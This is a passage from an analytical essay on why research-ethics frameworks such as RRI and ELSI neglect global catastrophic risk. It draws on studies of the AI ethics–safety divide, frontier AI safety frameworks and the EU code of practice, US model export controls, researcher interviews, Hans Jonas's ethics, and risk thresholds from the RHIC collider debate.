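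Brundage's example of good public engagement concerns a global catastrophic risk. NASA worked with Arizona State University and others to hold two meetings and an online discussion about asteroids, including how to protect the Earth from them. A representative sample of the public learned the basic facts, explored several scenarios and questioned experts, and NASA had real options to choose between. The White House's 2016 workshops on AI, by contrast, were mostly lectures followed by questions. Asteroids are an easier subject than AI because nobody profits from making them more dangerous, but the meetings suggest that ordinary people can usefully discuss a very unlikely disaster.

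By 2019 Brundage wanted to add a question about how to prevent malicious or otherwise harmful uses of AI and how developers could cooperate to publish and deploy it responsibly. He had come to see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose makers cannot foresee every use. He therefore gave publication much more weight than he had in his earlier proposal.

His main example was GPT-2, a text-generating system that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce disinformation, so it released smaller versions first and watched what happened before releasing the largest. Brundage was directly involved in these decisions. OpenAI released the largest version that November, and a public website was running it in less than an hour.

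Staged release puts responsiveness into practice, since a developer can change its plans after seeing how people use a weaker system. It would offer less protection against a catastrophe, because the weaker versions might be harmless and give no warning, and a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

### Counting the papers that cross the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how far researchers in AI ethics and AI safety discuss each other's concerns. They collected 3,555 papers, up to 9 July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers were the complete proceedings since 2018 of the field's two main conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took an existing collection of safety papers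 and added work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, for a total of 1,780.

An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. A paper that never mentioned the other field scored 1, and one that was mainly about it scored 4. The integration score measured how far the paper brought the two fields' concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 or 4 as high, which gave four possible combinations of high and low scores. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not find online.

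| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Of the papers, 95.4 per cent fell into the disengaged group. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to reject the other side's approach outright, for example by arguing that talk of future extinction hides the harm AI is doing today. Safety researchers were more likely to include ethical concerns, though often without discussing what ethicists had written about them.

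The figure of 95.4 per cent is less alarming than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the dispute, but their scores cannot distinguish a refusal from the dispute being irrelevant to a paper's topic. Someone who writes about a statistical test for bias in medical software, for example, may have no reason to mention extinction. The study also does not compare other pairs of neighbouring fields, so it cannot show whether this much separation is unusual.

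The counts for the three rarer groups are less certain than the main result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group, but only 100 of those inside it. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, the model could plausibly have misclassified up to 3 per cent of the rest. That would be about 100 papers, which is many compared with the 163 in the rarer groups, but the disengaged share would still be above 90 per cent.

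They also agreed with the model only moderately at first. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons convincing. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not an independent test of the model.

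The collection also leaves out social media and online forums such as LessWrong, where AI safety researchers do much of their arguing. It treats ethics and safety as separate categories and excludes "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that brings social science into safety research and may be where much of the mixing between the two fields happens. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also did not study how funding or personal relationships keep the fields apart.

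### Where the two fields meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the problems they addressed and found that some concerns belonged almost entirely to one field. Only the safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk or discussed what the world might be like once AI is as capable as people, while involving affected people in design and what someone can do after an unfair automated decision came up only in the ethics papers.

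But the researchers found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- AI systems whose workings people cannot understand or explain
- badly specified goals and requirements
- unreliable tests and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that fail when real conditions differ from their training data
- malicious use

Ethicists and safety researchers often want different things from the same research. An ethicist may study explanations of a computer's decisions because a person refused a loan needs to know what to change. A safety researcher may examine a model's internals to find out whether it will behave dangerously. Better tools for understanding AI could help both.

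AI ethics and AI safety engage with each other most directly over human values. About a third of the papers in the bridging and confrontation groups discussed moral reasoning or methods for training AI to follow people's preferences, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. Safety researchers have developed ways to give a system values, and ethicists ask whose values it should have. None of the bridging or confrontation papers dealt with making AI robust against attack, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

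Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to examine the 163 papers in the three rarer groups more closely. It identified a theme about anticipating catastrophe and disputing how people describe it. The theme appeared in 44 per cent of the bridging papers, 44 per cent of the confrontational ones and 21 per cent of the coexistence papers. That comes to about 55 papers, or fewer than 2 per cent of the whole collection. Catastrophe is thus a common subject in papers that engage with both fields, but such papers are rare.

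The same analysis suggests several questions that neither field can answer well alone. Researchers on both sides doubt that current tests measure what they are meant to. Safeguards can conflict, since some methods of reducing toxic language have made models biased against marginalised groups. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) may help people misuse it, but keeping them secret concentrates power in a few companies. Only six papers examined whether many AI systems that are individually safe could be dangerous together. Other papers asked how to stop competition between developers from weakening safety, and how to give public oversight real authority.

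Outright disagreement was surprisingly rare. The model recorded 1,254 instances of a paper taking up a particular risk or remedy, and the paper contested it in only 17 of them (1.4 per cent). In most, the paper endorsed it or accepted it with conditions. This may mean that the two sides mainly disagree about priorities rather than about whether the other side's problems are real. But nobody checked the model's labels against an independent human reading, and 17 objections seems low for a set that includes 32 papers classed as confrontational.

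### Who works with whom

An earlier study, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), looked at researchers' collaborations instead of their arguments. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45 per cent matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent only ethics keywords, and about 9 per cent both.

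They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. A chain of no more than five collaborations connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the field labels at random.

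Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes from one field to the other. But the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the field labels, which weakens this evidence. Most networks of co-authors have a few very well-connected members, whatever their subjects. The boundary between the fields is real, but the study classed just over half of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, because their work matched keywords from both lists.

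Both studies conclude that AI ethics and AI safety are largely separate but share many problems. Their different methods make this conclusion more convincing, although both collections include AIES and FAccT papers and both teams used language models to sort them. The share of mixed papers in the keyword count was much larger than the share of bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found. This makes sense, because it is much easier to use another field's words than to discuss its arguments.

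Roytburg and Miller describe two disputes behind the separation. Many ethicists think that concern about extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming. Engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a system. Both complaints have some merit, but neither justifies ignoring the other field. Money spent preventing an engineered pandemic would not necessarily have gone to research on biased hiring software, and a vague demand may still be about a real injustice.

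They also argue that the divide has spread to policy. They say international reports on AI safety have focused on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness but not long-term catastrophe. The claim about safety reports is overstated, since the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 has a section on bias.

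### What the rules cover and who can stop a project

The same division appears in the documents that guide AI projects. A workbook for civil servants from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, applies RRI to AI (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023, in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*). AI companies have written their own frontier safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with its AI Act.

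| Document | Harms that count | Who is consulted | What can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie and colleagues' workbook | Loss of autonomy, loss of human connection, poor or hazardous results, injustice | People the project may affect | The project team's own judgement |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025 version) | Severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself | Mainly the company's own safety advisers | A decision by the company's leaders that safeguards are insufficient |
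| EU code of practice | Large-scale risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Usually independent evaluators, and the EU's AI Office | The company's own limits on risk, backed by the Commission's legal powers |

The workbook adapts EPSRC's AREA framework and adds a first step, considering the context of the work. Teams assess the project's effects on people, discuss those effects with them where appropriate, and record what they did. Leslie and colleagues want teams to ask at the planning stage whether an AI system is the right approach, which is a better starting point than the SPICE panel had. But the workbook sets no level of danger at which a team must stop.

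The workbook also does not list mass death among the harms, although its concern for the wellbeing of the whole biosphere would cover it. The omission is reasonable for most of the workbook's intended readers, since a council that uses AI to predict road repairs will not cause a global catastrophe. It matters more for some of the other examples, such as software that simulates battlefields to make armed forces more effective.

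Newer work in the RRI tradition has not necessarily moved closer to catastrophic risk. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) propose "Responsible Research with AI", a framework based on disclosure, guidance that varies with how AI is used, an honest public account of its effects, and proportionality. The collective risks they consider are to research itself. For instance, scientists who all use similar models may study a narrower range of subjects, and doctoral students may never learn skills that they leave to AI. These problems are serious, but they are quite different from the possibility that AI helps somebody make a pandemic virus.

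The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets separate thresholds and safeguards for a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger counts as new if nobody could have caused the same harm in the same way without advanced AI.

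These tests help a company focus on a few urgent dangers, but they could also exclude some catastrophes. A slow decline of the kind Nathan and Hyams call a "boring apocalypse" might fail the last test until it was too late. A danger nobody can yet measure would fail the second, even if it was the worst of all. Discrimination would usually fail too, because it tends to build gradually and courts or regulators can often correct it.

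"Catastrophic" also covers much smaller harms in AI policy than in the study of global catastrophic risk. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would count as severe under OpenAI's definition but would not threaten civilisation. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has an even lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A low threshold makes sense for prevention, because safeguards that stop a small biological attack may also stop a large one, but it is no guide to how much more to spend on preventing the large one.

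*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 frameworks, including OpenAI's, with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores each company on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

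Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without definitions that outsiders could check. Most had almost no process for finding dangers that were not already on their lists. The companies often said that they "may consider" pausing development, which leaves them free not to pause. Several also judged risk partly by what their competitors were doing, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could use that to justify lowering theirs.

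The scores have their own weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues based the criteria on an ideal framework that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped develop. They assessed companies' written promises, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They also acknowledge that low scores are natural in such a young industry. Even so, vague limits are a problem in any document meant to prevent a catastrophe, because nobody outside the company can tell when it has broken its promise.

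Governments have started to give the frameworks some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though what would count as a violation remains unclear. A company could presumably reduce its legal risk by committing to less in its framework.

The EU's code comes closest to combining the two fields. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Under the same procedure, they must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

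Companies must consider the four dangers, whereas a risk to rights counts only if the company finds that it comes from the model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. Unfair lending by one bank would instead fall under other parts of EU law. The code mentions community consultation only as one of several ways to gather information, so a company can comply without consulting the public.

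Signatories promise to continue with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. The AI Act adds an outside check by the European Commission, which was due to gain the power from August 2026 to fine developers and to make them restrict or withdraw a model. Those powers go well beyond anything in AREA or the workbook, though officials would still have to recognise the danger in time to use them.

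*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, notes that many systems for governing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would probably require action. It adds that other dangerous industries have compulsory standards, enforcement and legal liability, while for AI such measures are only beginning or do not exist. The survey also notes that competition gives the companies most responsible for the danger a reason not to act on it.

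### Early access and export controls

In 2026 the US government moved some of these decisions towards its security agencies. A workshop that Brundage ran in Oxford in June 2017 had considered a similar possibility. Its 11 participants, most of them experts, sketched four futures for AI, which differed in whether countries and companies competed or cooperated and whether governments treated AI as a security matter. In the more "securitized" futures, a government might classify research, develop AI mainly for military purposes and impose strict export controls.

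The participants found it useful to separate the two questions because people often assumed that a security approach must also be competitive. One group imagined a future called "Collective Security" or "AI Arms Control", in which large governments and technology companies cooperated against dangers such as malicious software and attacks by small groups. RAND's plan for preventing mirror life is also a cooperative security policy.

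The American measures of 2026 were closer to the competitive kind. A presidential order in June called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

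Early access could be valuable because government specialists may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company does not, and 30 days might be enough to find a serious problem before millions of people can use a model. But it comes late, after the company has trained the model and when its staff may already be using it. Thieves could steal the model, or it could cause harm inside the company, before any public release.

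Export controls are less suited to this risk, because their main purpose is to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and a model that helps people make a virus is just as dangerous in the hands of an American. The controls on Anthropic also came late, like the Dutch export licence for Fouchier's bird flu paper. Still, the Anthropic case shows that a government can quickly take a leading AI model out of use, which no ethics committee has been able to do.

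The public has had little chance to judge whether officials use this power well. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the government would not disclose details of the arrangement. Officials have good reason to hide tests that show how to misuse a model, but much less reason to hide which dangers they test for or how serious a danger must be before they ask a company to delay a release.

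## Why the frameworks leave catastrophe out

In most of the seven cases, someone eventually examined the catastrophic risk, but seldom the people a funder had asked to consider how the research might affect society. Two small interview studies, one of scientists and one of policymakers, provide the most direct evidence of why. Neither focused on the people who write ethics frameworks, so much of the answer has to come from the cases.

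### What scientists told interviewers

For their 2022 article, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 researchers, about half in artificial intelligence and half in biotechnology. They started with their own contacts, asked those people for more names, and then looked for people who would make the group more varied in seniority, field, gender and policy experience. More than a third were at the top of their fields, and four fifths worked in the United States. The interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes and covered the researchers' views on global catastrophic risks, how well those risks were being governed, and what might improve matters.

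Many of the scientists cared most about finding out how something works, which Nathan and Hyams call the "engineering mindset". One senior AI researcher would have preferred never to think about policy, which he found "boring and distressing". The scientists assumed that experts had to help govern their own fields, but hardly mentioned the other people the risks would affect. They explained their colleagues' behaviour mostly in terms of money and careers. They also mentioned academic fashions, the effect of disasters such as 9/11, and in a few cases effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

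Several scientists thought they were unusual in caring about policy at all, and they often had the most to say about a neighbouring field. One who had watched the DNA synthesis industry develop its safety norms was "amazed" that people designing new proteins had nothing similar.

Researchers who work on a technology early, while it is still easy to change, tend to disregard their influence over it, and scientists in neighbouring fields worry about the technology but can do little about it. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment". The mirror-cell project is an example, since its team could have changed the goal at any time but needed the help of immunologists and ecologists to see the danger. Asilomar is a counterexample, because leading researchers in the field called for the pause themselves.

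The scientists mentioned neither RRI nor ELSI when they discussed how to change the culture of research. Nathan and Hyams take this as further confirmation that the frameworks do not deal with catastrophic risk, and as a sign that scientists see them as an outside agenda. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because about 12 of the 15 scientists worked in the United States, where few funders use RRI, and the published list of interview topics includes neither framework. The absence of ELSI is stronger evidence, because ELSI began as an American programme and half the group worked in biotechnology. But these scientists may not think of ELSI when they discuss privacy either, in which case its absence here would not show that it neglects catastrophe in particular.

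The engineering mindset also explains only part of the omission. It may well make scientists reluctant to think about policy, but it should make them just as reluctant to think about consent or biased data, and the frameworks cover those subjects. Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that several of their themes apply to the governance of research in general. Besides, social scientists and officials did most of the work of developing RRI. The interviews help to explain why few scientists demanded a question about catastrophe, but not why the frameworks never included one.

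### What policymakers said

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews with 16 people involved in policy on AI or biotechnology. Some worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others for companies and civil society groups. Not all of them dealt directly with catastrophic risk. The interviews ran from late 2019 into 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through. In late 2019, a senior government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster had made the need obvious.

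Many of the 16 interviewees doubted that existing institutions could cope with a catastrophe. Some of the obstacles they described are built into politics. States compete with each other, elections encourage short-term thinking, and public health agencies struggle to keep their funding between emergencies. But officials also neglect catastrophic risk more or less by accident, because they are busy and have no familiar way to talk about it. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Another said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested the term "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that in a few years they could raise the subject with a four-star general without coming across as a "doomsday prepper".

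In the most relevant story, someone who worked to influence legislators persuaded a senior congressional aide that one catastrophic risk deserved more attention, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. The change led to significant spending on ethics research related to that risk, although the member of Congress hardly understood or cared about the subject. This is one person's account of their own success, but it suggests that ethics funding may sometimes omit catastrophe simply because nobody has asked to include it.

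### A view from inside responsible innovation

Brundage was better placed to explain the scholars of responsible innovation. He was a doctoral student working in their field when Beckstead interviewed him in April 2014, and he had also read most of the writing on AI from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk.

According to Brundage, scholars of responsible innovation mostly studied what was happening in laboratories or would happen soon, whereas the institute often looked more than 20 years ahead. These scholars thought technology forecasts had a poor record, so they wanted institutions that could adapt to many possible futures. Technology assessment also often concentrated on the median case rather than the worst case, which is the concern of existential risk. When social scientists came across apocalyptic visions, they usually thought them implausible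 and tried to explain why people held them. Brundage attributed this partly to a long history of similar fears and failed predictions, and partly to ignorance, since he suspected most people in the field had never heard of the institute.

These are one student's impressions from more than twelve years ago, and he offered some of them as speculation. But he knew both sides unusually well and had no obvious reason to make his own field look bad.

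He also said that people in responsible innovation were sometimes interested in the long-term effects of technology on social justice, but not very interested in existential risk. If scholars are willing to look further ahead on other subjects, a short time horizon cannot fully explain why they leave catastrophe out.

### Is the omission a matter of principle?

The philosopher Hans Jonas, a forerunner of responsible innovation, put human survival at the centre of ethics. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that technology had given people power over the distant future, and that older moral rules were inadequate for actions on that scale. *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Guillaume, 2019) quotes one version of his new rule, which is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human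 life".

Jonas also proposed a "heuristics of fear", a rule that we should heed the forecast of catastrophe when forecasts disagree, even if nobody can show that it is probable. This goes further than the precautionary principle, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as the evidence improves, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away.

By the time von Schomberg defined RRI, survival was no longer an explicit aim. *Responsibility*, a philosophical article that compares the two thinkers, notes that Jonas's responsibility is a moral duty with definite content. Von Schomberg's is a way for innovators and the public to respond to each other, and its moral aims have to come from somewhere else. The article calls this a "demoralization of responsibility". The phrase identifies what changed, but it is a little harsh, because von Schomberg specified that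 the aims should come from European law, and they include safety.

The change was reasonable because people disagree about what makes a future good, and a framework that settles the question in advance leaves the public little to discuss. However, hardly anyone favours human extinction, so a framework could name survival as an aim without imposing much on anybody.

The philosopher Paul Ricoeur observed that Jonas's rule could make everyone responsible for everything. Jonas answered that people are responsible only as far as they have both knowledge and power. This helps, but they often lack the knowledge. It is harder to see what the rule recommends when either choice could lead to catastrophe. Someone who heeds the worst forecasts about solar radiation management would reject it for fear of failed monsoons and war, but would also demand it for fear of extreme warming. They would then have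 to compare the probabilities after all.

Nobody seems to have decided to exclude catastrophes, and nothing in the idea of anticipation limits how bad a consequence may be. But the frameworks deliberately specify a process instead of an outcome, which left each project to decide what to anticipate. The remaining explanations are about why so few projects anticipated the worst.

### Short horizons and typical outcomes

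Suppose a line of research has a one in a million chance each year of killing all eight billion people. That is an average of 8,000 deaths a year. Yet anyone who assesses its most likely effect will write "no deaths" and will almost certainly be right. Even over 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is only about one in 20,000. An assessment of the median case, the kind Brundage described, would miss this risk.

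The history of nanotechnology supports this explanation. Researchers shifted their attention from self-replicating machines to the particles already in products, which was defensible because nobody had a plan for building the machines. The mirror-cell team had much less excuse for concentrating on molecules, because the cell was the goal of its grant.

A short time horizon does not fully explain the omission. In the bird flu experiments, a more contagious virus was a possible result of current work, so even reviewers who looked only a year ahead could have considered it. A focus on typical outcomes may have mattered more in this case, because most experiments with dangerous viruses end without an escape. SPICE also shows that people working in the RRI tradition can look far ahead when a funder asks them to, since its panel required the team to describe future uses of a technology that did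 not yet exist.

### Distrust of forecasts

Drexler's assemblers gave scholars a reason to distrust predictions about technology, and Nordmann turned that distrust into a philosophical argument. Recombinant DNA research may have had a similar effect on biologists. One scientist told Nathan and Hyams that, because the research had turned out to be quite safe, biologists had come to think "there was nothing to worry about".

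Jonas's answer to this, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, was that "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it is unjust to mock the alarmists when no disaster follows. This is fair to people whose warnings led to precautions, but it provides no way to distinguish their warnings from warnings about a danger that never existed. For example, the containment rules that followed Asilomar may have prevented a serious accident, or may have been unnecessary.

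Distrust of forecasts is a good reason to doubt anyone who gives a date for molecular manufacturing, but not to ignore a danger that can be recognized without a forecast, such as the escape of a virus that a team is about to make. People who distrust forecasts can also end up making one, as did those who said in 2019 that powerful AI was too distant to matter.

Brundage's colleagues preferred instead to build institutions that can adapt. This approach suits nanoparticles, because regulators could restrict a harmful one after the first evidence of injury, but it is a poor fit for mirror bacteria.

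### One project at a time

Funders usually apply RRI to one grant application at a time. If a thousand projects each carried the one in a million risk described above, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them killed everyone would be about 0.1 per cent a year and 9.5 per cent over a century. The average toll would be eight million deaths a year. But each reviewer would see only a thousandth of the danger, and someone who watched all thousand projects would more likely than not see no catastrophe for almost 700 years.

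This explanation fits high-containment laboratories well, because no American agency is responsible for their combined risk. It also fits AI well, because very few of the papers that connect ethics and safety consider whether many individually safe systems could be dangerous together.

Mirror life and nanotechnology do not fit the explanation that reviewers miss catastrophic risk because they assess projects one at a time. A single mirror-life project could have created the whole danger. Congress asked the National Academies about the entire field of nanotechnology, and their committee still did not discuss the release of self-replicating machines. Reviewing a whole field can reveal the total risk only if the reviewers look for it.

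Reviewers of one project among 1,000 can reasonably leave the total risk out of their assessment, since they don't control the other 999. But someone then has to tell them how much risk one project may take.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Physicists faced this question when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a new particle collider, RHIC. Some people worried that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert all the matter they touched and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists examined the danger, and both had theoretical reasons to think it was not real. They also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there, so the chance of a disaster cannot be very large.

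Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that the second kind of evidence was much less reassuring than the physicists claimed. One group calculated that the chance of destroying the Earth during the collider's ten years was below one in 50 million, and added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But a risk of one in 50 million every ten years adds up to a 63 per cent chance of destruction over 500 million years. The other group initially wrote that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the comment after Kent criticised it. As Kent understands it, the US government had by then authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the original paper.

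These figures are upper limits, and the true risk was probably zero. Kent argues that anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to accept a risk of that size. A one in 50 million risk of killing all six billion people then alive corresponds to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that politicians would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of CERN's panel on the subject called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But people calculate this way whenever they compare risks of different sizes, and the method may even be too lenient, because most people think one huge disaster is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

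The physicists had no agreed standard to apply, and the standards that Kent discusses are extraordinarily far apart:

| Source of the standard | Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths among six billion people |
|---|---|---|
| First version of one group's paper on RHIC ("a comfortable margin of error") | About 1 in 10,000 over ten years | 600,000 |
| Reported limit of Arthur Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, for the first bomb tests | 3 in a million | 18,000 |
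| Main limit in the other group's paper on RHIC ("safe and stringent") | 1 in 50 million over ten years | 120 |
| "Asteroid test": no more dangerous than a natural asteroid strike | About 1 in a billion a year | 6 a year |
| Kent's extension of British policy on radioactive waste | Far below 1 in a million billion a year | Far below 0.000006 a year |
| The same policy, counting future generations | Far below 1 in 10 billion trillion a year | Less than a trillionth of a death a year |

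Compton's figure seems to have had no calculation behind it. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed the asteroid test as a possible justification for the RHIC limits. Kent objects that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out how many die of natural causes.

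Kent's own figures start from a British rule that operators of a radioactive waste site should keep reducing the risk until it is below one in a million a year. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so the acceptable chance should be at least a billion times smaller. Kent then multiplies the loss by another ten million to count the people who would otherwise live during the next billion years.

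The arithmetic is sound, but the result would be very hard to apply. Nobody could show that an experiment with a dangerous virus, even one likely to produce a valuable vaccine, had less than a one in a million billion chance of causing a global catastrophe. Kent replies that benefits may justify a risk, but that scientists should then say so instead of calling the risk negligible. Kent also thinks further research could have lowered the limits for RHIC considerably if anyone had taken the problem seriously beforehand.

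Kent is most persuasive on who should decide. Physicists had no special knowledge of how much danger the public would accept, and some of them wanted the experiment to go ahead. Kent therefore wants society to agree on limits before a particular experiment is under consideration, in a debate that includes experts with no stake in the result. Choosing a limit is partly a moral question, and the public has as much right to a view on it as physicists do, so it would suit the public engagement that RRI recommends.

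Ethics frameworks probably leave catastrophe out partly because they set no limit on acceptable risk. A reviewer who reads that a project has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe has nothing to compare that figure with, whereas a reviewer who checks how a project handles personal data can consult the law. Neither SPICE's criteria nor UKRI's policy on misuse sets a level of danger at which work must stop. But the lack of a number cannot be what distinguishes ethics frameworks from security rules, because the American policy on pathogens bans a "substantial risk" without quantifying it either.

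### Leaving the subject to security bodies

Ethics scholars may also have assumed that security bodies were already dealing with catastrophic risk. The organisers of Asilomar said they excluded biological weapons because a treaty already banned them. The division between ethics and security continues in Horizon Europe, where applicants complete a separate assessment for each.

This is the best explanation for pathogens, and the division is sometimes defensible, because reviewers have to keep some of the details secret.

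The explanation that ethicists left these risks to security bodies works less well elsewhere. No security body was dealing with grey goo or mirror bacteria when the ethicists passed over them. Even for pathogens, the dates fit poorly. The genome programme drew up its first list of topics in 1990, more than twenty years before the first American policy on dual-use research, so it could not have been deferring to that system of review. Its limited remit is a simpler explanation for the omission. UKRI uses the same application questions for ethics and misuse, so the existence of security bodies does not force ethicists to drop the subject.

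### Distrust of security and catastrophe

Some scholars have thought about catastrophe but dislike how others discuss it. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris objected to claims that bioweapons are easy to make, and many AI ethicists regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

Scholars in the humanities have a related objection. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which a disaster must be both global and terminal. A genocide that destroys a whole people therefore counts as a local event, and mass suffering around the world does not qualify if humanity survives it. Someone who thinks about the history of colonialism may reasonably distrust a scale that ranks such events second.

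Bostrom can consistently regard genocide as a terrible evil, because a definition of existential risk does not rank moral wrongs. But people use the definition to decide what to study and fund, so the suspicion has some basis. It has less force against the broader idea of global catastrophic risk, which includes disasters that most of humanity would survive.

Distrust explains some of the gap in AI and synthetic biology, but hostility is probably not the main cause. Rabinow, who wanted to replace ELSI, warned loudly about bioterrorism. The campaign groups that criticised the new Asilomar meeting in 2025 also used the language of existential threats. Even in AI, far more papers ignored the other field than rejected its concerns, which suggests indifference or specialisation more than opposition.

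### The psychology of rare events

People often judge how likely an event is by how often it has happened. Nathan and Hyams point out that this method fails for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to remember an earlier case. They also cite a survey in which people did not expect an existential catastrophe within the next 500 years, and a study suggesting that people do not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a lesser catastrophe.

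In their article on scientists, Nathan and Hyams argue that this confusion about rare events makes catastrophic risk either easy to dismiss or "the domain of a band of obsessives". The engineering mindset then gives scientists a respectable excuse to dismiss it. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from earlier psychological research, not from anything the 15 interviews could measure.

The Lego workshops in synthetic biology fit the explanation, since few of the young researchers thought of any risk worse than stress or a failed career. Those are good answers to a question about the risks people experience, and few junior researchers could do much about a pandemic.

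However, security officials presumably have the same psychological biases as ethicists, so the biases cannot explain why the subject ended up with security officials rather than ethicists. The biases also seem fairly easy to overcome. Once somebody raised the subject, the scientists whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed readily discussed threats to humanity, including threats well outside their expertise. NASA's public meetings on asteroids had a similar result. Rare catastrophes seldom come to mind unprompted, which is a reason to include a question about them on the form.

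### Which explanations matter most?

No single explanation covers all seven cases, but the mirror-cell project rules out several as the whole answer. No security agency had taken over the subject, and the whole danger lay in one project. Nobody had to trust a speculative forecast, because the cell was the project's stated goal. The remaining explanations are that people tend to discuss whatever is already in the laboratory, and that nobody on the team had the specific job of asking about the worst case.

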